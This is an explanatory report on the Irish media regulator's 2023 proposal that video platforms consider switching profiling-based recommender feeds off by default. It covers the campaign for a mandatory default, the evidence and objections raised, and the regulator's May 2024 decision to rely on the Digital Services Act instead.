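# Coimisiún na Meán and the proposal to turn profiling-based recommender feeds off by default

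## What the regulator proposed in December 2023

Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's regulator for broadcasting, video-on-demand and online safety. On 8 December 2023 it opened a public consultation on its first binding rules for video-sharing platforms, such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. An appendix to the consultation paper described further measures the regulator was considering for later. One measure concerned recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the content a platform shows each user. It would require platforms to consider keeping feeds based on profiles of their users off until a user switched them on.

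### Feeds with and without a profile

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, such as interests or behaviour. A platform that profiles its users records what each one watches, likes, shares and skips, and uses the record to predict what that person will respond to next. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes this prediction as the core of almost every large social media feed. The software estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post it could show, then ranks the posts from the highest estimate to the lowest. Platforms measure engagement differently. YouTube predicts how long someone will watch a video, while Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, comments and reshares.

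A feed can also work without a profile of the user. The simplest kind shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, along with whatever those accounts have reshared. This is what people usually mean by a "chronological feed", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Twitter worked almost entirely this way until 2016. A platform could instead show everyone in a country the same list of popular videos. Johnny Ryan, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), suggested in a submission to the regulator, *A binding Code against toxic algorithms* (2023), that users could pick categories from a menu and have human editors fill them.

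All of these feeds still select and order content, so they are recommender systems too. Switching profiling off removes only one of the software's inputs. It may not change the software's goal, since a list of the most-watched videos still promotes whatever people watch. *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened, treats the goal as what matters most. It argues that a personalised feed could aim for long-term value to the user instead of clicks, and that there are more options than today's default feeds and chronological ones.

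When a profiled feed is off by default, a platform can offer it but cannot start it until the user chooses to turn it on. A ban would stop the platform from offering the feed at all. Under a right to opt out, the user has the same options as when the feed is off by default, but the feed runs from the moment they open an account until they find the setting and change it. The default therefore determines which feed people get if they never change their settings.

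### An Irish code with European reach

The regulator was established in March 2023 under a 2022 Act that rewrote much of Irish broadcasting law and gave the regulator the power to make online safety codes. These are binding rules for the services it designates. A code may set standards for how services moderate content and how they deliver it, and the power over delivery, as worded, is wide enough to cover the design of a feed. When it prepares a code, the regulator must consider the level of risk, especially to children, whether each provision is proportionate to the nature and scale of the services, and the rights of both platforms and users. It can amend a code at any time, provided it consults first. *Draft Online Safety Code Published*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, put the maximum fine for a breach at €20 million or 10% of the provider's relevant turnover, whichever is greater.

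EU law required Ireland to have such a code. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) governs television, on-demand services and video-sharing platforms across the EU. Its Article 28b requires each member state to ensure that video platforms established there protect children from content that may impair their development. The platforms must also protect the general public from incitement to violence or hatred, and from content that is a crime to spread under EU law, such as terrorist material. The article lists measures for platforms to take as appropriate, including flagging tools, age verification and parental controls, but the list does not mention recommender systems. The regulator meant to put Article 28b into effect through the Online Safety Code (the Code).

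A second EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), came fully into force on 17 February 2024 and covers a much wider range of online services. The regulator enforces it in Ireland alongside the European Commission. The DSA places extra duties on very large online platforms (VLOPs), which the Commission designates once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other things, VLOPs must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems.

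Irish rules on video platforms matter beyond Ireland because so many of the companies have their EU headquarters there. In December 2023 the regulator designated ten services as falling under its jurisdiction, which the European Audiovisual Observatory lists as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, TikTok, Tumblr, Udemy, X and YouTube. The Code applies to a platform based in Ireland wherever in the EU its users are. *Irish Online Safety Code* (2024), from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, likewise describes the draft as applying to platforms established in Ireland "on an EU-wide basis". An Irish default could therefore have determined what users in other EU countries saw when they opened these platforms.

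### Where the default came from

The idea of turning profiling-based feeds off by default did not start with the regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Call For Inputs* (2023), published on 11 July, put 23 questions to the public about what a code should contain. Its short passage on recommender systems dealt with harm that builds up over many videos. A vulnerable person might see a long run of videos about beauty and fitness, none of them objectionable alone, which together increase the risk of an eating disorder. In Question 20, the regulator asked how the Code should deal with such feeds. It suggested a few possible remedies, such as mixing different types of content or interrupting a negative feed with something positive, but did not raise profiling or default settings.

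Coimisiún na Meán received 55 submissions, totalling almost 800 pages. In his submission for the ICCL, Ryan asked that the Code require platforms to keep algorithmic recommender systems off until a user decides to switch them on. He wanted the rule to apply generally, but "in particular" to systems that process special category data, such as data on political views, religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing this data except on limited grounds, and Ryan argued that the only one platforms could use was the user's explicit consent. On his reading, a feed that draws on someone's politics or health already had to be off until that person agreed to it.

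Other respondents wanted something narrower, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Summary of Submissions to Call for Inputs* (2023), prepared by the consultancy CommSol. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, asked for recommender systems to be off by default for minors. Rape Crisis Network Ireland proposed a quota that would let an algorithm choose only a limited share of what a user sees. Google replied that any risks from feeds should be handled under the DSA's risk assessment regime. Meta pointed out that the AVMSD does not address the subject, and that the EU legislature had deliberately exempted smaller platforms from the DSA's duties in this area. TikTok asked for general principles that would leave platforms free to change their methods.

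Coimisiún na Meán gathered these views in section 6.4 of its *Consultation Document*, issued in December 2023. The section lists nine suggestions from respondents for making recommender systems safer, including two that are the ICCL's defaults. Eight of the nine reappear, in nearly the same words, as draft measures in Appendix 3. The appendix omits the option of a feed curated by experts around the user's interests, which was Ryan's main example of what a platform could offer in place of profiling.

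Ryan had asked for a mandate, but the appendix listed his proposals only as measures that a platform "must at a minimum consider".

The regulator gave two reasons for acting on recommender systems. It thought video affects people more strongly than other formats do. It also noted respondents' warnings that smaller platforms carried content such as methods of suicide, which their systems could recommend to children. It recorded that industry respondents opposed any provision on recommender systems.

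### The status of Appendix 3

Appendix 1 of the consultation paper was the draft Code, which the regulator intended to finalise in the first half of 2024, and Appendix 2 was draft guidance to go with it. Appendix 3 contained "supplementary measures" on safety by design, support for users affected by harmful content, and recommender systems, along with some draft guidance on those measures. The regulator said in sections 1.4 and 6.1 that it did not intend to include the supplementary measures in the first Code. They were at an earlier stage of consideration and might form the basis of later updates, subject to consultation and any Irish and EU approval procedures. One of the paper's 28 questions dealt with Appendix 3. In it, the regulator asked only whether there was anything it needed to be aware of as it developed its thinking.

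As of December 2023, the draft supplementary measures bound nobody. A reader could easily miss this, because the appendix heading, "Draft Supplementary Measures for inclusion in the Online Safety Code", doesn't mention a later edition, and the measures use "shall" and "must", as finished law does. Any discussion of their legal force is therefore about what they would have done if the regulator had later moved them into the Code unchanged.

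### What section 1.3 would have required

Section 1.3 of the appendix covers recommender systems, starting with a general duty. Platforms would have had to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, so far as practicable, to reduce the risk of harm from the way their feeds aggregate and deliver content, with particular concern for children.

The next sentence is much stricter. Platforms "must ensure" that their recommender systems do not expose a user to content which, in aggregate, causes harm. This sentence omits the qualifications about practicability and proportion, so read literally, it would put a platform in breach whenever the harm occurred, however careful the platform had been. The regulator did not explain how the two sentences fit together. In section 6.4 it described only the safety plan discussed below, which suggests that it did not see the strict duty as the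 main part of the scheme. Section 9 of the draft Code would have softened the duty somewhat by allowing the regulator, when judging compliance, to consider whether an obligation was impracticable or disproportionate for a particular service.

Platforms would also have had to report to the regulator on their recommender feeds, annually or at whatever other interval it set.

Each platform would also have had to prepare, publish and carry out a recommender system safety plan, with effective measures against five risks. Recommender systems might: expose users to content that is harmful in aggregate; amplify content that is harmful to children or the general public; show children content that is harmful to them; help adults form online relationships with children they do not know; or encourage a child to spend so long on the service that it endangers the child's physical, mental or moral development.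 Respondents had raised excessive use as a problem for users in general, "especially minors", but the draft addressed it only for children.

In preparing the plan, the platform had to consider eight measures and "explain whether and how it has given effect to them". In paraphrase, they were to:

- stop one type of content from dominating a feed, and include a minimum of content that users would view positively;
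- let users reset a profiling algorithm, so that it works as if they were new to the service;
- review content effectively before recommending it to large numbers of people;
- keep data about adults' use of the service out of recommendations for children;
- keep children's posts out of adults' recommendations, and children's accounts out of adults' view unless invited;
- turn recommender algorithms based on profiling off by default;
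- turn off by default those aspects of an algorithm that engage with special category data;
- remind users regularly that they can withdraw consent to profiling, and make withdrawing as prominent and easy as consenting.

Some of these measures were already common practice. TikTok had told the regulator about a "refresh" button that gives users a feed as if they had just signed up, which is roughly the same as the proposed reset. The proposed defaults would have been a bigger change.

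The general default switches off the whole profiled feed, so the platform could not tailor a new user's feed even to a harmless interest in cookery until the user asked. The special category default switches off only "these aspects" of an algorithm. A platform that adopted it alone could still learn that a user likes cookery and football and recommend content accordingly, but it could not use the user's religion or health until the user chose otherwise. A platform could also adopt both defaults. If a user then switched profiling on, the sensitive part would presumably stay off until the user made a further choice.

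The narrower default may well be harder to build. It covers algorithms that engage with special category data "explicitly or implicitly". A platform that labels a user "Catholic" does so explicitly. But a ranking model trained on viewing history may have no such label and still show more religious videos to a person who watches Mass online. The appendix gives no test for when such a system engages implicitly with religion, and doesn't explain what it would mean to turn off only that aspect.

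VLOPs could have met the duty to prepare and publish a plan by extracting the relevant parts of the risk assessments and mitigation measures they already produce under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, provided the extracts addressed all the risks and measures in section 1.3. A VLOP whose DSA assessment did not cover turning profiling off by default would have had to write something new. This option applied only to preparing and publishing the plan, so VLOPs would still have had to meet the general duty and the strict duty on aggregate harm, and provide the regular report.

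The draft guidance in section 2.3 of the same appendix is weaker still. It is advice to platforms and creates no duty. The regulator "encourages" platforms to let users reset the algorithm or its data, "or that recommender algorithms based on profiling are turned off by default". A platform could therefore follow this advice by offering only a reset button. The guidance does not mention special category data. Elsewhere in the section, the regulator recommends that platforms assess the safety of their recommender algorithms and put safety ahead of engagement.

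### A platform that keeps profiling on

Suppose section 1.3 had entered the Code as drafted. A video platform too small to be a VLOP shows every new user a profiled feed and publishes a safety plan that covers the five risks and each of the eight measures. The platform has limited how much of a feed any one topic can fill, added a reset button, set up human review for fast-spreading videos, and separated children's accounts from adults'. It explains in the plan that it has not adopted the two defaults, because it believes new users would find an unprofiled feed dull and leave.

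That platform would have met the duty to consider and explain, so the regulator could not have fined it merely for leaving profiling on. The platform might not even have had to give a reason. The appendix calls for an explanation of "whether and how" a platform has given effect to each measure, and a bare "we have not" arguably answers that. In section 6.4 the regulator wrote of platforms explaining the choices they have made, which suggests that it expected reasons, but that section was commentary and would not have been part of the Code.

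The platform would still have been in breach if it had left the special category default out of its plan, or if it had published the plan and then let the human review lapse, since it had to implement what it published. The regulator could also have judged the measures ineffective against one of the five risks and demanded better ones. It might have had the default in mind, though section 1.3 does not make it the required remedy. If a teenager on the service was harmed by weeks of dieting videos, the strict duty on aggregate harm could have applied even if the paperwork was complete.

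A competitor that turned profiling off by default would still have had all the same duties. Its list of popular videos could also fill up with dieting clips, and the default would have given it no safe harbour. Legally, the default was one possible way to achieve an outcome, and the binding parts of section 1.3 mostly concerned that outcome.

### The consultation period

The regulator did little to advertise the proposal. Its press release announcing the consultation (Coimisiún na Meán, 2023) covered age verification, parental controls and illegal content. The accompanying questions and answers, *Draft Online Safety Code* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2023), covered similar topics, and neither document mentioned recommender systems.

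New Atlas' *Ireland wants input on disabling video-sharing platform algorithms* correctly reported that platforms would have to "consider" turning these feeds off by default. It also reported that the measures were not meant for the first Code, although it placed them in the draft Code itself. When the regulator issued a revised draft without the measures in May 2024, the campaign group ICCL (2024) stated that an earlier draft had included "requirements" for companies to turn off systems based on intimate profiling. The December measures would only have required platforms to consider this step and account for their decision, and they were in an appendix separate from the draft Code.

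The consultation was due to close on 19 January 2024. The regulator had warned that it would extend the deadline only in exceptional circumstances, but it later moved the date to 31 January. On 17 January it took the supplementary measures and the rest of the package to its Youth Advisory Committee, which advises it on the interests of children and people aged 25 and under. Coimisiún na Meán's *Response to Consultation* (2024) reports a final count of 1,398 submissions, up from 55 the previous summer, and says a significant number concerned recommender systems.

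## The campaign for a mandatory default, and the arguments on each side

The ICCL asked for a mandatory default in September 2023, three months before the regulator published Appendix 3. In that submission, Ryan urged the regulator to act on recommender systems first if it wanted to reduce hatred, racism and incitement to terrorism. He thought this would probably work better than finding and removing individual posts, and would avoid intruding on freedom of expression. In a footnote, he wrote that bullying, self-harm and child sexual abuse would need other measures, such as content moderation and action on addictive design. Suicide and self-harm nevertheless became central to the campaign that followed.

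### From the December text to the joint submission

The ICCL welcomed the December text as if it were already an order. In *The European Commission must follow Ireland’s lead*, which it issued on 14 December 2023, Ryan praised the regulator for "forcing Big Tech to turn off its toxic algorithms". Irish Legal News' *Ireland ‘leading the world’ in regulating Big Tech algorithms* carried the same quotation but reported that platforms would only have to consider turning them off.

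The ICCL also sent the European Commission a report urging it to copy the Irish measure. By 20 December a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had written to the Commission with the same request, according to ICCL's *Joint submission on the draft Online Safety Code* (2024). They wanted it to apply the measures across the EU under Article 35 of the DSA, which covers how VLOPs mitigate systemic risks. Two MEPs, Kim van Sparrentak and Paul Tang, tried again with a letter on election disinformation about two months before the European elections of June 2024. Turning off personalised recommender systems by default was one of the letter's "two very simple steps". Buijs (2024), in *The DSA, disinformation and the European elections*, doubted that it would be that simple under the DSA.

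In January 2024 the polling company Ireland Thinks surveyed a representative sample of 1,270 people for the ICCL and the campaign group Uplift. ICCL's *82% of the Irish public wants Big Tech’s toxic algorithms switched off* (2024) reports that the poll asked whether people favoured forcing social media companies to stop compiling "specific data about you" and choosing videos on the basis of it, except where the user had requested this. The question specified the data as sexual desires, political and religious views, health conditions and ethnicity. People could answer yes, no or not sure, and 82% answered yes.

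That wording fits the special category default quite well, but not the general one, which also covers harmless interests. The ICCL's headline and the joint submission, which counted the 82% as support for both defaults, therefore went further than the answers justified. Ireland Thinks also did not mention any drawback, such as a less interesting feed.

The question in a later YouGov poll was closer to the proposal for a general default. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* gives results from 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland in May 2024. Of these, 61% wanted companies to stop "using behavioural profiling by default" and 9% did not. RTÉ reported that the Irish figure was 77%. Campaigners commissioned this poll too.

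The joint submission reached the regulator on 31 January 2024, the last day of the consultation. The ICCL coordinated it, and the more than sixty signatories included Age Action, the Irish Traveller Movement and a local branch of the Social Democrats, a political party. More than 1,000 people also sent the regulator near-identical emails asking it to make section 1.3 as robust as possible. Wagner Hatfield's *Consultation Responses to the Draft Online Safety Code* (2024), the summary the regulator commissioned, treats these emails as a petition. If the regulator counted each email separately, as its total of 1,398 responses suggests, they made up over 70% of all responses.

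Eighteen organisations, including Amnesty International and Global Witness, then wrote to Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the DSA at the time. In People vs Big Tech's *Letter to European Commissioner Breton*, they urged him not to block the Irish proposal and to recommend the same default to VLOPs.

### The amendments

The joint submission asked for these changes to the regulator's text:

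- Move the recommender measures from Appendix 3 into section 12 of the Code.
- In section 6.4 of the consultation paper, strike out "the choices that have been made about whether and".
- In section 1.3 of the appendix, strike out "consider the following measures and", and also "whether and".
- In the special category measure, replace "should have these aspects" with "must be".

The signatories must have known that the text did not yet impose a duty, because they wanted "consider" deleted. Yet they thanked the regulator for "your decision to require" the default in the cover letter that ICCL (2024) published the same day. The people who sent the emails also wanted the wording changed, and warned that platforms could otherwise carry on as before.

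The amendments would have removed the words "whether and", which applied to all eight measures in the safety plan. A platform would then have had to put every measure into effect, not only the two defaults. One of the others was effective review of content before recommending it to large numbers of people. The signatories described their submission as focused on the two defaults and did not discuss this wider effect.

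The last change was small but important because it would have required a platform to switch off the whole algorithm, not just the part that used sensitive data. If almost any system trained on viewing history engages with such data "implicitly", the narrower default would have become nearly as broad as the general one.

One amendment cited the wrong section of the draft Code. Section 12 dealt with advertising, as Wagner Hatfield's summary shows, and section 11 contained the duties about content.

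The signatories also wanted platforms to obtain explicit consent in two steps before using special category data, keep notifications off by default, and give up infinite scrolling and autoplay videos. They wanted the Code to make platforms rank content by signs of quality, such as where it came from and who made it, instead of by engagement, a change that turning profiling off would not have achieved.

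### Harm

Campaigners argued that profiled feeds cause serious harm, that turning them off by default leaves users free to choose, that platforms can already switch profiling off, and that they won't do it unprompted. The figure they cited most often as evidence of harm came from Facebook's own researchers, who concluded in 2016 that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". The ICCL adds that internal research confirmed the finding in 2019.

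The figure concerns suggestions of groups to join, so it provides little direct evidence about video feeds. It also lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If the same tools had prompted 64% of people who joined gardening groups, the figure would reflect how people found groups of any kind on Facebook in 2016. The tools would still have helped extremist groups to grow, which was the researchers' point, but would not have favoured them over other groups.

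The campaign's main YouTube figure has a similar gap. The figure comes from a crowdsourced investigation by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which involved more than 37,000 volunteers. Mozilla published it in July 2021, although Ryan dates it to 2022. YouTube's recommender system had presented 71% of the problematic videos that the volunteers saw. How strongly this counts against the system depends on what share of the volunteers' ordinary viewing it also supplied, which the campaigners did not give.

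A 2023 test by Amnesty International bears more directly on profiling. Its researchers opened a TikTok account posing as a 13-year-old interested in mental health, and within an hour the feed was recommending videos that encouraged suicide. The feed seems to have followed the account's apparent interests. Such a test shows that the harm can happen, but not how often it happens to real children.

Other evidence suggests that a user's viewing history is only part of the problem. Echo Live's *Government urked to support bill forcing social media firms to turn off* describes an experiment in which researchers set up test accounts as male. All of the accounts received masculinist, anti-feminist or other extremist content within 23 minutes, whether or not they had looked for it. The platforms might have used the accounts' stated sex, which would still be profiling, or promoted whatever was popular.

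The signatories also included two personal stories from Uplift's members. In one, a child described how short videos in their father's Facebook feed had slowly radicalised him. The other was about a young woman's suicide, and the Irish Examiner drew on it for the headline *Girl's suicide cited in call to regulate social media*. Her relative wrote about websites and people who had encouraged her to see more of them, but did not mention a recommended feed.

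Technology Ireland, an industry association, replied that recommender systems help keep the online environment safe and trusted because they connect users with relevant, high-quality information. They could do this, since they can demote posts as well as promote them. But a system built to maximise engagement will favour high-quality information only where that information is also engaging, or where the platform adds a separate rule.

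The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion accepted that recommender algorithms often drive users towards divisive and harmful content, but it preferred regulating how platforms build them, so that they empower users, to removing them altogether. This objection applies less to a default than to a ban, though it is a strong reason not to treat a default as sufficient. Many campaigners agreed that a default would not be enough. In a response to the European Commission's work on election risks, People vs Big Tech and other groups listed turning profiling off and moving away from engagement as two separate steps.

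### Experiments with other feeds

If profiled feeds cause harm, people who switch to another kind of feed should fare differently. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether switching feeds changes people's political opinions. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

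Switching on X's algorithm increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. In an earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, turning off Facebook's algorithm also made no measurable difference to political attitudes.

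The explanation seems to be the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media, which counts against Technology Ireland's claim about high-quality information, at least on that platform. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and continued to follow them after the algorithm was turned off. Their chronological feeds then kept showing those activists' posts.

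This result suggests that the Irish proposal would matter most for new users, who haven't yet chosen accounts to follow under the algorithm's influence. Existing users might notice little change in the first few weeks. The comparison is imperfect because people who were already using the chronological feed may differ from those who weren't. The study also lasted only seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests this may be why the study found shifts in opinion on current issues but none in party identification.

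The experiment does not isolate profiling, because X's algorithmic feed differs from its chronological one in several ways. The algorithmic feed includes accounts the user does not follow, changes the order of posts, and promotes what X chooses. The chronological feed is also personal, because each user has chosen whom to follow. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) raises this problem with using chronological feeds as a test.

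That paper describes an experiment closer to the Irish proposal, on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with random content for randomly selected users among the 8 million in the experiment. This breaks the link between what people watched before and what they see next, but it also stops the platform from ranking videos by engagement, so the design still combines two changes. None of these experiments isolated profiling, which would require comparing a profiled feed with one that is the same for everyone, such as a list of the most popular videos.

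*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how a chronological feed would affect attention. In the model, users engage less on average and spread their engagement more evenly over the prominent accounts they already follow. This gives some support to Ryan's view that extremists depend on amplification for their large audiences. But users who already follow an extremist would still see that account.

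### Choice

The signatories called the default an "elegant and restrained measure" because anyone who wanted a profiled feed could still have one. They also asked whether the regulator should go further and prohibit feeds based on profiling and special category data. FuJo, a research institute at Dublin City University, made a similar argument for a mandatory default, saying that it prohibited nothing and only required a conscious effort from people who wanted recommendations.

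Meta's Irish company answered that users of the largest platforms already have a choice under the DSA, which does not require the unprofiled option to be the default. Ireland's Department of Children wanted the Code to address recommender safety, but asked only that users have at least one option without profiling.

The importance of the default depends on how many people would change it. The signatories gave no figures on how many users pick an unprofiled feed when they can, and Wagner Hatfield's account of industry's objections contains none either. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because people may not choose an option that the platform has made hard to find.

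Surveys don't settle the matter. MLex's *Tech body criticizes planned EU law as survey shows consumers back personalization* (2025) reports that more than 70% of 10,500 consumers said personalisation saves them time, in a survey commissioned by the technology industry association CCIA. A person could agree with that and still want to decide whether a platform profiles them, so the result is compatible with the campaigners' polls.

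People who have moved to a service with chronological feeds tend to like them, with some reservations. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, a social network whose feeds are nearly all chronological. Most preferred these feeds to those on Twitter or Facebook. One liked being able to see clearly what had been posted while she was away, but another missed having an algorithm push the most relevant posts to the top. These people had already chosen Mastodon, so their views are a poor guide to what the average TikTok user would do.

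People vs Big Tech objected to platforms inferring interests from how people behave, an objection that would still allow an unprofiled feed built on interests that users state themselves. Such a feed would partly answer Technology Ireland's point about relevance, though a platform learns much less from a stated interest in football than from a month of viewing.

The quality of the default feed would affect how free the choice was. Ryan warned in September 2023 of "malicious compliance", in which platforms would make the unprofiled feed as unattractive as possible, for example by showing random videos, to turn users against the rule. He expected competition to discourage this, since users might leave for a better service. But a bored user could more easily switch profiling on than leave. A platform that earns more from profiled feeds might therefore gain from a dull default.

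### Practicality

Ryan called switching recommender systems off "technically trivial" and pointed out that news websites use editors instead. The joint submission argued from existing law. The GDPR already requires platforms to control special category data separately and to be able to stop profiling a person who asks them to, and the DSA already requires a feed without profiling. The signatories reasoned that a platform that obeys these laws must have the necessary switch, so changing the default would add no technical burden.

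The argument about the DSA is strong for the largest platforms, because they must offer an unprofiled feed anyway. It doesn't extend to smaller platforms, because the duty binds only very large online platforms (VLOPs), as Coimisiún na Meán noted in its response to the consultation. Udemy, which sells professional training and is not a VLOP, complained that imposing comparable duties on a service like its own would be excessive.

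The argument about special category data is weaker, because a legal duty to separate data does not prove that a platform is able to. Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* explains that even when an advertiser chooses harmless criteria, the platform's system decides who sees the advert and can pick up on sensitive characteristics without anyone intending it to. A video feed that learns from behaviour could do the same. The signatories argued in advance that any difficulty in separating the data would result from the platform's own unlawful conduct. That may be a good legal answer, but it does not explain how to remove religion from a ranking model. Switching off the whole model, as their amendment required, would avoid the problem.

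Turning off a profiling-based feed is also easier than building a good replacement. The eighteen organisations that wrote to Breton asked regulators to encourage alternatives, including feeds built on users' explicit feedback and a market in which other companies could supply the recommendations. People vs Big Tech, which signed both texts, has written that the wider redesign it wants can't be achieved "with one quick switch". It listed five kinds of change, the first of which was turning profiling off by default.

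### Voluntary action

Few respondents disputed that platforms would leave profiling on unless they were forced to turn it off. The signatories cited industry's opposition to any provision on recommender systems as proof that only a rule would work. They also cited Facebook's handling of emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook gave a reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Its own research found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to be misinformation, but the company kept amplifying them until late 2020. This is good evidence that Facebook was slow to act on a known risk, though the fault lay in how it measured engagement, not in its profiles of users.

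More recently, a Dutch court ordered Meta to remove deceptive design from Facebook and Instagram and to let users easily choose a feed without profiling. According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, Meta made the changes only for users in the Netherlands, where the court had jurisdiction, and not in the rest of the EU.

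## Why the Code left the measure out

On 27 May 2024 the regulator published its response to the consultation and a revised draft Code with no measure on recommender systems. In the response, the regulator agreed that these systems can harm children but said it would tackle the problem through the DSA rather than a second Irish code.

### The decision of 27 May 2024

The regulator gave its position in section 4.2 of the response and repeated most of it in section 5. After reviewing the submissions, Coimisiún na Meán still thought that these systems "can play a significant role" in harming minors. It listed four risks that platforms should avoid when they design feeds for minors:

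- feeds whose content does harm as it builds up, for example by drawing a child down a "rabbit hole";
- feeds that keep minors on the service for so long that it harms them;
- wider circulation of content that is harmful or unsuitable for their age;
- recommendations that draw on a profile of a minor, unless users can adjust the profiling through settings designed for children.

A feed whose design did not avoid these risks was, in the regulator's view, "likely to be unsafe for minors".

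Most of this list carries over from the December appendix, but the item on profiling is new. In December the regulator had treated switching off profiling as a possible remedy for other harms. Now it counted the profiling of minors as a risk in itself. The exception is wide, though, and nothing in the list calls for profiling to be off by default. A platform could show a 14-year-old a profiled feed from the moment she opened an account and still avoid the risk by giving her settings that a child can use.

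The regulator had also narrowed its concern from all users to minors. The December measures had covered content harmful to the general public, and both proposed defaults would have applied to adults. None of the four risks in the May response concerns adults, and the regulator's passages on recommender systems do not mention special category data. Campaigners who worried about political extremism among adults therefore got no answer.

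The regulator proposed three steps. It would support the European Commission's investigations into whether recommender systems comply with the DSA. It would use its own supervisory powers to check whether the systems comply with Article 28, which protects minors. It would also help develop guidelines under Articles 28 and 35 through the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators that advises the Commission. The regulator considered these steps "the most appropriate to address the harms caused by unsafe recommender systems" and did not propose to pursue a supplementary code "at this time".

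Those last words left the regulator free to return to the idea. Other passages in the response made the outcome look even less settled. The introduction described the supplementary measures as "still under consideration", and the regulator wrote that it was still reflecting on the submissions about recommender systems. But it also said that it might issue guidance on safety by design and on support for users, and it did not say this about recommender systems. It was unclear whether the regulator would keep even its mild December advice to offer a reset button or turn profiling off by default.

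### The adopted Code

The regulator published the revised draft and sent it to the European Commission on the same day. An EU directive on technical regulations required a standstill of three to four months, during which the Commission and other member states could comment (Lacourt, 2024, *Online Safety Code notified to the European Commission*). The regulator adopted the final Code on 10 October 2024 and published it on 21 October (Lacourt, 2024, *Irish regulator adopts Online Safety Code*).

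None of the 17 sections in Coimisiún na Meán's *Online Safety Code* (2024) is about recommender systems. The specific duties in Part B cover matters such as terms and conditions, age assurance, advertising, parental controls and complaints. In the foreword, Online Safety Commissioner Niamh Hodnett named "the harmful impacts of recommender systems" as a root cause of harm online, but she presented this as a problem for the regulator's whole framework to address. That framework also includes the DSA and an EU regulation on terrorist content.

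Part A contains a general duty to take appropriate measures to protect children from videos that may impair their development. The regulator would probably struggle to turn this into a duty to switch off profiling, because under section 10.5 of the Code platforms are to meet the general duty through the measures listed in the AVMSD, and that list does not mention recommender systems.

### The charge of a "U-turn"

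Public discussion often conflates three explanations for the omission. The regulator said it had never intended the measure for the first Code, and that the DSA already dealt with recommender systems. Platforms and their trade associations went further and argued that an Irish rule would conflict with the DSA.

Ryan called the revised draft a "dangerous U-turn", and ICCL said the regulator had removed the measures from the Code. The regulator replied, in RTÉ's *Not enough or too much?*, that the default was "not intended to be in the first Code".

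The December text supports the regulator on this point. The recommender measures were outside the draft Code, so the regulator had nothing to remove from it, and platforms would only have had to consider turning profiling-based feeds off by default. Ryan's further claim to RTÉ that there had been "consensus about what to do" was wrong, because industry respondents had opposed any provision on recommender systems from the start.

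However, the regulator's reply was incomplete. In December it had presented the measures as a possible basis for later updates to the Code, but in May it stopped pursuing them. Although the regulator had not committed to the measures, this was still a retreat, and the original plan for the first Code cannot explain it.

### Relying on the Digital Services Act

The regulator's other explanation does account for the retreat. When asked on RTÉ radio why the Code did not cover algorithms, Hodnett said that the DSA already required platforms to mitigate the harmful effects (The Irish Times, *Regulator targets harmful video-sharing content with updated code and fines*, 2024). In the response, the regulator pointed to the DSA's extra duties for VLOPs and to its rule that all platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems.

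The regulator left the measure out based on its judgement of which law would work best. It did not say it lacked the power to make its own rules.

Appendix 3 had already taken account of the DSA by letting VLOPs reuse parts of their DSA risk assessments. But in February 2024 the DSA began to apply to all online platforms, which gave the regulator powers it could use at once. Between December and May, the European Commission also opened investigations into TikTok and Meta that dealt partly with recommender systems and children. A regulator in that position could reasonably prefer to try its new powers before writing a second set of rules on the same subject.

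The choice left a gap for adults on smaller platforms. Article 28 of the DSA protects minors on all the video platforms that the Code covers, but the duties to assess systemic risks and offer an opt-out apply only to VLOPs. The only DSA rule the regulator cited that helps adults on smaller services is the duty to explain how the feed works and what options the user has. The danger from smaller platforms had been one of the regulator's reasons for acting in December, but its response did not explain how it would deal with that danger for adults.

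Even for VLOPs, the DSA requires only an opt-out, which is the arrangement that campaigners wanted to reverse.

### The argument that Ireland could not add its own rules

The industry argues, on two premises, that Ireland may not add a default of its own. The first premise is that the DSA is a maximum harmonisation law, so member states may not add their own rules on matters within its scope. CCIA Europe based this on Recital 9, a passage in the DSA's preamble which says that member states should not adopt or keep additional national requirements on such matters. The second premise is that recommender systems are within the DSA's scope, because it contains rules on them.

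Several companies applied this reasoning to Appendix 3. RTÉ's *ICCL expresses dismay as 'toxic' algorithms not covered by online safety code* quotes TikTok as saying that the possible guidance on recommender systems went "significantly further than" the DSA and conflicted with it. Wagner Hatfield reports that LinkedIn, Google and Meta's Irish company complained more broadly that the supplementary measures exceeded the AVMSD and encroached on areas that the DSA regulates exhaustively.

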